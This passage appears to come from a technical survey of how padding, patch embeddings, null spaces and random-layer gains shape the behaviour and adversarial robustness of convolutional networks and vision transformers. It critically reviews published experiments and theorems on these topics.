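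Yi compared all the gains, not just the largest, and found that the average difference between the zero-padded and wrap-around gains shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This is plausible, since the share of border pixels shrinks at the same rate. Yi also claims that an adjusted version of the wrap-around list matches every zero-padded gain to within a constant over n, but that can't be right for the smallest gains. The filter (1, 2), which computes x_j + 2x_{j+1}, has a frequency response between 1 and 3 in magnitude, so a wrap-around layer never shrinks an input. With a zero after the last pixel, the input (1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, …) gives zero everywhere except at the last position, where the output halves in size with every added pixel. On a line of ten pixels, this layer has a gain below 0.002. Zero padding can thus create an input direction, concentrated at one edge of the image, that the layer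 almost eliminates but that barely affects the average over all gains.

### Blind spots in an object detector

Alsallakh and colleagues began studying padding after a detector found a small, clearly visible traffic light in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next, where the light had moved slightly up or down. The detector was a published model built on MobileNet. They ran it on images with one traffic light at varying positions and found a horizontal band in which it failed. In one road scene, it gave a light in this band a score of 7%, but the score was high when they shifted the image so that the light left the band.

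To find the cause, they gave the detector an all-zero image. The first layer's output was constant because the padding zeros matched the empty image. The biases had added constants to that output, so the zeros padded around it no longer matched, and the second layer produced different values in the outermost row and column on each side. These deviations grew thicker with each layer, and from about the eighth layer they spread inward as visible lines. The part of the network that scores possible traffic lights treated some of these lines as evidence for background.

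The layer matrix alone doesn't explain such a band because it leaves out the biases, which matter here because the ReLU and the detection threshold come after them. If the missing neighbours at the border push a value well below zero, the ReLU outputs zero, and a faint change in the image doesn't change that output.

Stride made the problem worse by applying the padding unevenly. A 3 × 3 filter at stride 2 on eight pixels centres its windows on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7. The first window includes a zero on the left, but the last ends at pixel 8, so the zero on the right goes unused. With nine pixels, the filter uses both zeros. ResNets halve the resolution five times, so the padding is even throughout only if the side of the image is one pixel more than a multiple of 32. At the standard 224 pixels, all five steps use more padding at the top and left than at the bottom and right. Networks trained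 at this size learned lopsided filters next to the strided layers.

The main remedy for the detector was mirror padding that repeats the border pixel, which is the same as replicate padding when the padding is one pixel wide. After this change, the detector found traffic lights inside the former blind spot, and its scores were nearly uniform across the image, although the right and bottom borders remained difficult. Retraining with mirror padding raised the average precision, which the table gives for different overlaps between the predicted box and the true one.

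| Required overlap | Zeros | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 50% | 49.58% | 57.00% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 90% | 0.007% | 0.02% |

For ImageNet classifiers, Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged the images to 225 × 225 by adding one row and one column of constant pixels. After retraining, the filters were much more symmetric, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in five networks, for example from 75.65% to 76.01% in ResNet-50. Enlarging the images to 226 × 226 did not improve accuracy further in the two networks they tried, which they took as evidence that the gains came from evenly applied padding rather than image size.

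That comparison is weaker than it looks. Images of 225 and 226 pixels both shrink to 113 after the first strided layer, so both get even padding in the other four strided layers. Both also end in an 8 × 8 map instead of 7 × 7, and the larger map could itself improve accuracy. Changing the padding at 224 pixels gives better evidence, because the maps keep their size. Wrap-around padding raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.93% to 70.28%. Leaving out the missing pixels and rescaling the sum raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.61%. Blurring before subsampling, described in the previous section, also made the filters more symmetric, perhaps because it softens the step between the zeros and the image.

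*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes units that respond to the padding itself and argues that most networks trained with a fixed padding value probably contain them. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined a network that models the responses of biological neurons and found a group of units in a late layer that responded strongly to every stimulus. The group disappeared when the researchers sampled only from the centre of the maps, and they attribute it to padding.

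### Padding modes under attack

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of padding and four filter sizes, ten times each. They then attacked 1,000 test images with three attacks from AutoAttack: APGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction; and Square, a random search that doesn't use gradients.

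The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the smallest and largest filters, with accuracy on unchanged images in brackets. The results table doesn't give the attack size, but the other results suggest changes of up to 1/255 per pixel for ordinary training and 8/255 for adversarial training.

| Training | Filter | Zeros | Reflect | Replicate | Wrap-around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3 × 3 | 8.52% (90.26%) | 5.79% (90.15%) | 4.90% (90.13%) | 4.69% (90.10%) |
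| ordinary | 9 × 9 | 39.18% (88.22%) | 34.81% (87.25%) | 36.39% (87.03%) | 30.52% (87.50%) |
| adversarial | 3 × 3 | 36.88% (71.84%) | 36.82% (73.11%) | 35.91% (70.79%) | 32.09% (69.17%) |
| adversarial | 9 × 9 | 37.49% (73.51%) | 37.25% (73.90%) | 36.89% (72.24%) | 31.09% (71.53%) |

With ordinary training, zero padding gave the best robust accuracy at every filter size. Filter size had a much larger effect than padding mode. With zero padding, larger filters raised robust accuracy from 8.52% to 39.18%. Padding width grew with filter size, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, though Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that filter size matters more. Under larger changes, of up to 8/255, all the ordinarily trained networks did worse than guessing.

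With adversarial training, reflect padding matched zeros under AutoAttack and, with 3 × 3 kernels, was 1.27 points more accurate on unchanged images. Averaged over the separate attacks, zeros were never the best choice. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that AutoAttack hides differences between padding modes, because it begins with APGD, against which zeros do best, and runs the other attacks only on images the model still classifies correctly. But a real attacker can also pick whichever attack works, so accuracy after all the attacks is arguably more relevant, and by that measure zeros and reflect padding perform about equally well. Gavrikov and Keuper used test images to decide when to stop adversarial training, which may inflate all these figures slightly.

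The matrices explain only part of this ranking. An attacker can't change a padding zero, while reflect and replicate padding turn one altered pixel into several. Both did worse than zero padding after ordinary training. But wrap-around padding, whose norm never exceeds the peak of the frequency response, did worst in all four rows. It is also the only mode that treats every position alike, so a stride-1 layer can't distinguish the border from the centre. The previous section gave an example in which insensitivity to shifts makes a classifier easier to fool, and something similar may be happening here, though the experiment doesn't test this.

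Gavrikov and Keuper also mapped where successful attacks changed the images, using 3 × 3 filters and the larger attacks. In ordinarily trained networks, attacks with a per-pixel limit changed the whole image, with anomalies in the outermost pixels or those next to them. APGD and, less clearly, FAB changed these pixels more than the rest, and Square changed them less. Attacks with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change mostly targeted the centre, where the objects in CIFAR-10 are. However, APGD also made larger changes at the border when the network used reflect or replicate padding. This fits the matrices, because copying pixels can raise the gain there. After adversarial training, most of the anomalies under per-pixel limits vanished, which suggests that they depended on the trained weights and not on the padding alone.

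The attacks concentrated their changes at the border even though border pixels have fewer paths to the output under zero padding. The path counts assume equal weights everywhere, and a per-pixel limit gives an attacker no reason to leave weak pixels unchanged. The concentration also doesn't show that the border caused the mistakes. Testing that would require removing the border part of each change and checking whether the attack still works.

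### What padding is worth

Padding is used mainly to preserve resolution. Each unpadded 3 × 3 layer removes two rows and two columns, and in a residual network the smaller output can no longer be added to the block's input. Gavrikov and Keuper removed the padding from their 3 × 3 networks and inserted zeros only where the output and input are added. This shrank the last feature maps from 8 × 8 to 4 × 4. Accuracy fell from 90.26% to 87.19% on unchanged images and from 15.23% to 9.80% under APGD with changes of up to 1/255. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 71.84% to 67.40% on unchanged images and from 40.22% to 38.60% under APGD with changes of up to 8/255.

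Gavrikov and Keuper then enlarged the images from 32 to 48 pixels a side to make up for the lost rows. With ordinary training, this brought accuracy on unchanged images back to 89.69%, but accuracy under APGD fell to 0.20%. A per-pixel limit allows an attacker to make a larger total change to a larger image, though they consider the drop too large for that alone to explain. They also tried extending the images with invented surroundings. The ordinary-training results for the two methods are identical in every column, so one set is probably a copying error. With adversarial training, the invented surroundings gave 40.62% accuracy without an attack and 29.00% under APGD, lower than the 47.80% and 31.50% for plain enlargement.

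Zeros also let a network work out where in the image something is. With zero padding, the filter (1, 1, 1) turns six equal pixels of 1 into (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2), and a second such layer gives (5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5). The output now depends on the distance to the edge, although the input was uniform, and each further layer carries this information one pixel deeper. With wrap-around padding, the output would stay uniform. Alsallakh and colleagues cite several studies that link zero padding to knowledge of position, and note that uneven padding may be part of the reason. (Gavrikov and Keuper describe this literature the other way round, as showing that zeros make networks less dependent on position.)

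Whether position is useful depends on the task. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) studies networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. In its theory, a patch that includes padding zeros can match only patches from the same kind of border location in the training images, so the zeros restrict what the network generates near the edges. Position can be a clue in photographs of objects, which people tend to centre. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) replaces the zeros with values predicted from nearby pixels, and warns that a network for such photographs might then need another source of location information.

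In that work, a network enlarged images, and padding with predicted values slightly improved the result near the borders. The network learned to compensate for most of the border error under every kind of padding, including zeros. Its overall error was still slightly higher with zeros, perhaps because compensating uses some of the network's capacity. Compensation wasn't enough in *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025), where a network predicted the flow of hot rock inside a planet and both zeros and replicated values caused errors at the edges. When the simulation moved heat along with the predicted flow, these errors grew into false bubbles of hot material that destabilised the simulation. The researchers switched to separate learned filters for the edges and corners.

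Zero padding is also faster for image classifiers. Gavrikov and Keuper timed a single convolution with 32 filters of size 3 × 3 on a 32 × 32 input. It took 56 microseconds with zero padding, 74 with replicate padding, 77 with reflect padding and 133 with wrap-around padding.

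## What the first layers of ResNet-50 and vision transformers ignore

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and combines information across patches through self-attention. The embedding step is a convolution whose stride equals the width of its filters. With the common 16 × 16 patches, each filter covers one patch and then moves 16 pixels to the next, so the patches don't overlap. A 224 × 224 image divides into exactly 196 patches, so the layer doesn't need padding.

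The layer matrix therefore consists of 196 copies of the patch matrix, each acting on its own pixels, so it has the same gains, each repeated 196 times. If the patch matrix sends a change to zero, adding that change to any patch, or to all of them, leaves the layer's output exactly the same. Every later layer then receives the same input as before, so the network's output doesn't change either.

### How large the null spaces are

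A 16 × 16 colour patch holds 3 × 16² = 768 numbers. By the counting rule, an embedding with 768 filters may have no null space, one with 384 filters loses at least 384 dimensions per patch, and one with 192 filters loses at least 576. Over a whole image, 384 filters leave a null space of at least 75,264 dimensions out of 150,528.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed the null spaces of pretrained models in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*. The table compares their results with the smallest null space possible for the given number of filters.

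| Model | Patch | Numbers per patch | Filters | Forced minimum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 2,688 |
| ViT-base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 0 | 2 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
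| ViT-large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Training could have enlarged any of these null spaces by making some filters linear combinations of others, but it did so in only one model, by two dimensions. The size of a patch embedding's exact null space therefore depends almost entirely on the patch size and the number of filters, which engineers choose before training.

### Visible changes without effect

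A change in the null space can be large and easy to see. For example, Liu and colleagues put a conference logo over photographs. For each patch, they calculated the change that would turn it into the matching piece of the logo, used least squares to find the closest change in the null space, and added that instead. The predicted class stayed the same, and the network's confidence in it changed by about 0.0001. An exact null-space change would not affect the confidence at all, so this difference is probably rounding error.

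They also altered photographs to look like other photographs. To a person, the result resembled the second photograph, but the network still assigned it the class of the first, with roughly the same confidence. The resemblance was imperfect because the desired change didn't lie entirely in the null space. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most for a prediction, also matched those of the first photograph. Unlike ordinary adversarial perturbations, which change the prediction but are too faint for a person to notice, these changes are visible and leave the prediction the same.

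The null space gives little protection against a deliberate attack, though Liu and colleagues suggest it may help explain why vision transformers are robust. The embedding of ViT-small with 16 × 16 patches removes, on average, half the squared length of random noise with no preferred direction. It removes nothing from a change that follows the gradient, because the gradient at the input has no component in the null space. If the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount and uses only the sign of the gradient, some of the change falls into the null space, but the rest still affects the network.

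The measured accuracies don't suggest that a larger null space gives much protection either. ViT-small has a larger null space than ViT-base at both patch sizes the two models share in the table. Yet under FGSM attacks of 1/255 per pixel, ViT-small classified 13.79% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 25.65% for ViT-base. The models also differ in size and ordinary accuracy, so this isn't a clean test of the null space's effect.

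### Fine-tuning with noise the network tolerates

The layers after the patch embedding are nonlinear, so they have no null space in the strict sense, but they may still tolerate some changes to their input. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to search for such changes. They added the same large random noise to the patch embeddings of every image and adjusted it until it barely changed the network's output probabilities. Shuffling the entries of the resulting noise, which changes its direction but not its length, damaged the predictions, so the network's tolerance depended on the noise's direction.

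They then fine-tuned the networks with this noise, hoping to enlarge the set of changes the networks tolerate. In each of 20 rounds, they learned a new noise vector and trained the network for 40 steps on images with that noise. The method doesn't use noise from the null space of the patch embedding. Such noise would be of little use because it wouldn't change the input to the later layers.

The table shows results for ViT-small on ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted photographs, and a lower error on it is better. The last two rows come from fine-tuning with multi-step adversarial training. TRADES is a version of this training that also uses unchanged images.

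| Fine-tuning | No attack | FGSM | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.19% | 13.79% | 71.13% | 14.26% |
| learned noise | 77.47% | 25.95% | 55.98% | 25.67% |
| random noise | not given | 23.18% | 54.68% | 14.77% |
| adversarial | 70.53% | 39.37% | 81.74% | 21.36% |
| TRADES | 74.02% | 38.85% | 73.11% | 26.43% |

Random noise produced about three quarters of the learned noise's improvement under FGSM and a slightly lower error on ImageNet-C, so the special directions of the learned noise contributed little to these two gains. The learned noise has a clear advantage on drawings. Ordinary accuracy rose by more than three points, which suggests that the original network benefited from further training of any kind, so a comparison with fine-tuning on unaltered images would also help.

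Against a stronger attack that optimises each change over many steps, accuracy rose only from 4.63% to 9.37%. A ViT-base that had already received a form of adversarial training hardly improved, from an average of 43.41% to 43.61% over all the tests. The method seems to help mainly with unusual images, and adversarial training remains much better against attacks.

### Small gains that training leaves

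A layer may also have many low-gain directions outside its null space, and the number of filters does not determine how many. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured the gains of the patch matrices of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a ViT-base with 16 × 16 patches. In the table, "energy" means the sum of the squared gains.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the patch matrix | 64 × 147 | 768 × 768 |
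| Largest gain | 3.82 | 9.57 |
| Mean gain | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Median gain | 0.59 | 0.048 |
| Smallest gain | 0.00000008 | 0.00004 |
| Directions that hold 95.4% of the energy | 24 | 91 |
| Directions that hold 99.0% of the energy | 33 | 107 |

ViT-B's first layer has enough filters to preserve all 768 dimensions of a patch, but 661 of those dimensions together hold only 1% of the energy. The layer shrinks changes along half of its directions to less than a twentieth of their original size. This loss results from training, since the layer's shape doesn't force any. In ResNet-50, most of the loss comes from the shape of the first layer. It applies 64 filters to windows of 147 numbers, so at least 83 dimensions of each window have a gain of exactly zero. The table describes only the other 64, and the smallest gain among them is also practically zero, so training has in effect removed at least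 one more dimension.

The smallest gain of ViT-B may also help explain the two extra dimensions that Liu and colleagues counted. A computer treats any gain below some tolerance as zero, so these two may be directions with a tiny gain rather than part of a true null space.

The small gains probably arise because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so patches differ from one another in only a few ways. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 71% of the variance among clean 16 × 16 patches. The effective number of directions, calculated from the entropy of their shares of the variance, is only 4.8. Each training step changes a filter by a weighted sum of the patches in the batch, so the filter changes very little along directions in which patches hardly vary. Weight decay,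 if used, gradually shrinks the filter's initial weights along those directions. Variance can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B has substantial gains along about a hundred directions. Fine texture, for example, varies much less than brightness but can still help to identify an object.

The largest gains in the table are not directly comparable. ViT-B's windows don't overlap, so 9.57 is the operator norm of its whole first layer. In ResNet-50, each pixel lies in up to 16 windows, so the first layer's operator norm is between 3.82, the norm of the patch matrix, and 4 times that, about 15.3. It could be smaller or larger than ViT-B's.

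### Noise made for one model

Wang and colleagues used the low-gain directions to alter images so that only one chosen model can still classify them. They intend this for people who want to release data for use by a particular model and no other. The method needs the weights of the chosen model's first layer but no training. It finds all directions whose gain is at most a threshold τ, mixes them with random strengths into a noise vector δ, and adds δ to the image. If W is the patch matrix, the formula for the gains gives

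‖Wδ‖ ≤ τ‖δ‖

With τ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, even strong noise almost disappears in the first layer. For a vision transformer, the method repeats the same δ in all 196 patches, so the layer's whole output changes √196 = 14 times as much as the output for one patch.

The table gives ImageNet accuracies for five networks at a noise level of 20 dB. SwinV2-T and DeiT-B are vision transformers, and MambaVision-T is a hybrid that begins with convolutions.

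| Model the noise was made for | Without noise | With noise | Other four models with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| SwinV2-T | 80.9% | 71.7% | 4.3% to 12.9% |
| DeiT-B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 0.0% to 1.0% |
| MambaVision-T | 82.4% | 81.0% | 0.0% to 5.8% |

Models that also produce text behaved the same way. Wang and colleagues generated noise for InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, and added it to a photograph of a busy street. InternVL3 still described traffic and yellow taxis, while GPT-5 described something like multicoloured static.

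Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop for SwinV2-T to the way it later merges neighbouring patches. But later stages can only amplify a change that the first layer has passed on, so the noise must have noticeably altered the first layer's output. The number of filters may explain this. SwinV2-T applies 96 filters to patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which hold 48 numbers, so the layer's shape does not force it to have a null space. With only 48 dimensions, there are also few directions that training could have made the layer nearly ignore.

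The noise is strong. Wang and colleagues define the decibel scale on normalised inputs with a peak value of 255, so 20 dB corresponds to a typical noise value of 25.5, whereas normalised photographs have values between roughly −2 and 3. The method also calibrates the noise strength for each image, so the actual values may differ, but the altered images are meant to be unrecognisable to people.

At this strength, the noise in one patch of ViT-B has a Euclidean length of about 700, while the patch has a length of about 28. A gain of 0.0001 reduces the noise to 0.07. Another model with a similar spectrum but unrelated directions would apply a typical gain of at least 0.57, the mean in the table of gains, so the noise would leave its first layer with a length of 400 or more. The image could contribute at most about 270, and only if all of it lay in the direction with the largest gain. Most noise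 of this size would overwhelm a network, so the other models' failure is unsurprising and less informative than the chosen model's ability to keep working.

Stronger noise leaves fewer usable directions. Half of ViT-B's gains are above 0.048, which would turn noise of length 700 into a change of more than 30. Noise that strong is safe only in the directions with the smallest gains, and ViT-B may have very few with gains below 0.0001. Faint noise would be harmless in many more directions.

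Wang and colleagues also tested the noise on networks with the same architecture as the chosen model but different weights. On ImageNet, these networks classified 0.0% to 1.2% of the images correctly, with ResNet-50 scoring highest. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, they reached 8.2% to 21.0%. The weights determine which dimensions a layer loses, even though the architecture determines how many it must lose. Even a small difference in weights can be enough for the noise to do damage. If the second network responds to the noise with a gain of only 0.05, a change of length 35 still enters its later layers.

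Wang and colleagues also give a theorem about why other models fail. It shows that the more the noise directions overlap with another model's high-gain directions, the more the noise changes the output of that model's first layer. To extend this to a whole network, they assume that the later layers don't shrink the change too much. ReLUs can break this assumption by turning different inputs into the same zeros, so the evidence that whole networks fail is mainly experimental.

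Someone who wants to use the images with another model may be able to remove the noise. For a vision transformer with separate patches, the noise is the same tile in every patch of an image. Subtracting the image's average patch from each patch would cancel the tile and remove little else but the average colour, as long as the file stores the noisy values unclipped. Wang and colleagues instead tested two learned attacks. A reconstruction network improved the images by at most 0.7 dB, and other classifiers stayed at chance accuracy after fine-tuning on noisy images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who estimates the noise directions could project the noise out and restore some accuracy.

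The network ignores the noise only if it reaches the first layer nearly unchanged. JPEG compression of the noisy images at quality 75 reduced the accuracy of the chosen ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 68.4%. Compression changes the noise only slightly, but the noise is so strong that it can disturb the network even if only a small part of it leaves the low-gain directions.

### The overlapping windows of ResNet-50

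The argument is incomplete for ResNet-50 because the noise lies in the low-gain directions of the patch matrix, which describe a single 7 × 7 window. Neighbouring windows are two pixels apart and share most of their pixels, so noise that the filters cancel in one window may pass through in the next, as in the earlier example of four pixels in a ring.

In ViT-B, a tile the size of the stride has 768 numbers, and the noise only has to produce zero in each of the 768 filters once. In ResNet-50, a tile the size of the stride is 2 × 2 pixels in three colours, or 12 numbers. Repeating the tile gives every window the same content, which must produce zero in all 64 filters. Twelve numbers generally can't meet 64 conditions unless they are all zero. By the counting rule, the layer matrix as a whole need not have a null space either, although the patch matrix has one of at least 83 dimensions.

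Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their exact bound covers patch embeddings without overlap, but for ResNet-50 and MambaVision-T it covers only the local form used to evaluate the chosen model. This form appears to apply the noise to each window separately, and the resulting windows generally don't fit together into a single image. The other networks divide an image into different windows, so they need actual pixels as input. ResNet-50's 80.2% accuracy and the other models' near-zero accuracies may therefore not have been measured on exactly the same input, and the 80.2% doesn't show that ResNet-50 can classify a photograph hidden under such noise.

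In this evaluation, the later layers did not amplify the remaining noise overall. Wang and colleagues measured the change it caused at seven points along ResNet-50. At 20 dB, the change was 0.011 at the first point, rose to 0.102 at the sixth and fell to 0.005 at the last. With noise ten times as strong, ImageNet accuracy dropped by only 0.1 percentage points. The product of the layers' operator norms would be far too large to give a useful guarantee here, so they use local norms, which apply only along the path from an image to its noisy version.

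The first layer of ResNet-50 may still have low-gain directions that are real images. In its patch matrix, 33 directions hold 99% of the energy. That is more than the 12 input components that merge at each output frequency, so the layer as a whole need not have any small gains. But if those 33 directions are mostly smooth patterns, as the statistics of photographs suggest, the layer would respond only weakly to very fine stripes. The Fourier method for strided layers could test this.

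## Fewer or more filters than input channels: bottleneck and random layers

If the first layer of a network ignores a change in the photograph, no later layer can respond to it. Deeper in a residual network, a layer can ignore most of its input, and any change it ignores still reaches later layers through the shortcut. This happens in 12 of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50.

### A bottleneck beside an identity shortcut

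The second and third blocks of ResNet-50 take 256 channels of 56 × 56. Their inner branch reduces these to 64 channels with 1 × 1 filters, applies 64 filters of 3 × 3, and expands back to 256 channels. The narrow middle, called a bottleneck, saves computation. Its 3 × 3 layer has 36,864 weights instead of the 589,824 it would have with 256 input and output channels.

The first of these layers has M = 64 filters and C = 256 input channels, so it ignores at least 192 of 256 dimensions at every position. The filters are 1 × 1, so their windows don't overlap, and the ignored directions are the same mixtures of channels everywhere in the image. Training could have made some filters redundant, so the layer may ignore more. *SETOL* (2025), which applies random matrix theory to trained networks, holds that well-trained rectangular layers generally keep full rank. If this layer does, it ignores exactly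 192 dimensions. The first layer of ResNet-50 seems to be an exception, since one of its 64 gains is practically zero.

The shortcut in these blocks is the identity, so a block computes ReLU(x + g(x)), where g is the inner branch. If a change r lies in the null space of the 1 × 1 layer at every position, then g(x + r) = g(x) and the sum changes by exactly r, though the ReLU may remove part of it. In the remaining 64 directions per position, the branch can add to a change or cancel some of it.

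The third block has its own 64 filters, which generally ignore different directions. If a change is too small to switch any ReLU, it must meet 128 conditions on 256 numbers to leave both branches unaffected, so at least 128 directions per position pass through both blocks this way. The next stage starts with 128 filters, just enough to respond to all of them. A bottleneck therefore limits what one branch responds to, but later layers can still respond to the changes that branch ignores.

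### The gains of random layers

Before training, the weights are random, and the ratio of filters to input channels largely determines how the gains spread. Suppose the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/(Ck²), a common choice called Xavier initialization. With stride 1 and wrap-around padding, each entry of the block P(u,v) is a sum of k² weights, each multiplied by a phase of magnitude 1. Its variance is k² · 1/(Ck²) = 1/C for any frequency and filter size. At each frequency, the layer therefore multiplies the input by an M × C random matrix whose entries have variance 1/C.

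The Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem from 1967, describes the gains of large matrices of this kind. In the form given in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020), it places the squared gains between (1 − √(M/C))² and (1 + √(M/C))², apart from any forced zeros. The gains thus lie roughly between

|√M − √C| / √C and (√M + √C) / √C

According to *Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026), the law covers all the standard initialization schemes, not just those with normally distributed weights. If a scheme uses the variance g/(Ck²) instead of 1/(Ck²), every gain is multiplied by √g, so the ratios between gains stay the same.

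The squared gains at one frequency add up to about M, because the block has MC entries of variance 1/C. The average squared gain over the C input directions is therefore M/C, so the layer scales random noise by a factor of √(M/C).

| M/C | Nonzero gains | Forced null space | Factor for random noise | Largest gain relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 to 1.5 | three quarters of the input | 0.5 | 3 |
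| 1 | 0 to 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | none | 2 | 1.5 |

A random layer with a quarter as many filters as input channels, like the bottleneck, loses three quarters of its input directions. It scales the rest fairly evenly, and shrinks none of them to less than half their size.

When the layer has as many filters as input channels, it has no forced null space, but some of its gains are close to zero. It shrinks inputs along about 6% of directions to less than a tenth of their original size.

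With four times as many filters as channels, the layer has no weak directions, and every change comes out at least about as large as it went in. The gains are larger partly because the layer now has four times as many outputs of the same typical size. The last column of the table corrects for this. Its value is in general 1 + √(C/M), which falls as M grows, so adding filters makes a random layer respond more evenly, and an attacker who knows the best direction gains less over random noise.

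Stride has the same effect as removing filters. If the filter's side is a multiple of the stride S, the block has CS² columns and entries of variance 1/(CS²), so CS² replaces C in the formula. A random layer with 4 × 4 filters, stride 2 and M = C has the gains in the first row of the table.

For 3 × 3 filters and M = C, the layer matrix has gains from almost 0 to 2, so the layer has weak directions. The patch matrix would wrongly suggest that there are none, because it is a random C × 9C matrix with gains between 2/3 and 4/3.

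The formula is less reliable for layers with few channels, such as a first layer that takes RGB images, because the law is exact only in the limit of large matrices. The formula also assumes wrap-around padding, and zero padding can change the smallest gains.

### Bounding all the gains at once

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes one block, but a layer has N² of them, and a large gain at a single frequency is enough to give the layer a large operator norm. Theorem 3.2 of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) bounds the gains at all frequencies together, for random layers with wrap-around structure and normally distributed weights of the variance used above. If C ≥ cM and M ≥ c log N² for a certain constant c, then with probability at least 99% every gain outside the forced null space lies between two positive constants that do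 not depend on the image size or the numbers of channels and filters.

A standard way to bound the norm of a random matrix is to choose a finite set of inputs such that every input of length 1 is close to one of them, show that the matrix is unlikely to stretch any given member too far, and add up the probabilities that it does. This method fails for a convolution when applied to the whole input, which has CN² dimensions. The set would need a number of members exponential in CN², but a convolution reuses its weights at every position, so it has too little randomness to make each of those probabilities small enough.

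Daniely and Mehalel instead bound each frequency separately, where the input has at most 2C dimensions. With so few dimensions, the probability of failure falls exponentially with C, faster than the number of members grows. These probabilities are added over only N² frequencies, so the number of channels has to exceed a multiple of log N².

The proof uses c = 20,000 and limits of 0.05 and 30 on the gains. For a 56 × 56 map, the theorem would require about 161,000 filters and 3.2 billion input channels. At that ratio, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts gains between 0.993 and 1.007, so the constants are far from tight. The upper limit alone holds under much weaker conditions, with up to twice as many filters as input channels.

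### Adversarial perturbations before training

The upper limit is the part that Daniely and Mehalel need for their main result, Theorem 3.1. It concerns a network with several random convolutional layers and one random fully connected layer, which assigns an input to one of two classes by the sign of its output. For any fixed input with entries between −1 and 1, with probability at least 95% over the weights, one step of gradient descent on the input reverses the sign. The length of this step stays below a constant however large the input is. An input of D numbers that are mostly not close to zero has a norm of order √D, so the perturbation is of order

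‖x‖ / √D

This is essentially the smallest possible order, since even a single random linear classifier requires a change that large.

The proof shows that the output at x is at most a constant, that the gradient there has at least a constant norm, and that the gradient hardly changes within a constant distance of x. A step of the right length against the gradient therefore moves the output past zero. The last of these three facts relies on the bound on the gains, which limits how much a change in the input can alter the slopes of the activations in later layers.

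The number of filters affects the constants but not the order of the perturbation, and the gains may explain why. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer matrix. At each frequency, the squared gains sum to about M across M output directions, so their average is about 1 for every ratio M/C. A gradient with no preferred direction therefore keeps its norm on average, apart from the effect of the activations. Extra filters raise the operator norm, but a random gradient doesn't line up with the direction of the largest gain.

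The theorem requires:

- random weights, as at the start of training;
- a constant number of layers;
- layers that narrow, or at least don't widen too much (doubling is still allowed);
- a smooth activation with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU;
- wrap-around structure, with the same grid of positions in every layer and therefore no stride.

The number of channels in every layer must also be greater than a multiple of log N², but no greater than the number of positions. A colour photograph has only three channels, so it doesn't meet this condition. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for the ReLU.

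The theorem describes how vulnerability scales in very large random networks, but the constants in its proof are again too loose to guarantee a small perturbation for a photograph. For a single convolutional layer with a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope is 1/2 at zero and never exceeds 1, they allow a step of length up to about 29,500. A 224 × 224 colour image with entries between −1 and 1 has a norm of at most 388.

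An earlier theorem, from Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), covers more kinds of network but with larger perturbations. The proof rotates the channels of an input in the same way at every position, which doesn't change the distribution of a random network's outputs. If the activation is odd, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x), the output is nonnegative for at least half of all rotated inputs and nonpositive for at least half. In high dimensions, nearly every rotation is close to any set that contains half of them, so most inputs are close to one whose output has the opposite sign. The proof for the ReLU is harder because nonnegative and nonpositive outputs need not be equally common.

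| | Daniely | Daniely and Mehalel |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU or odd functions | smooth functions, not the ReLU |
| Depth | constant for the ReLU, any for odd functions | constant |
| Widening | any amount | limited |
| Stride | allowed | not allowed |
| Edges | no padding | wrap-around |
| Order of the perturbation | ‖x‖/√C at worst, ‖x‖/C for typical inputs | ‖x‖/√(CN²) |
| Finding it | proof of existence only | one gradient step |

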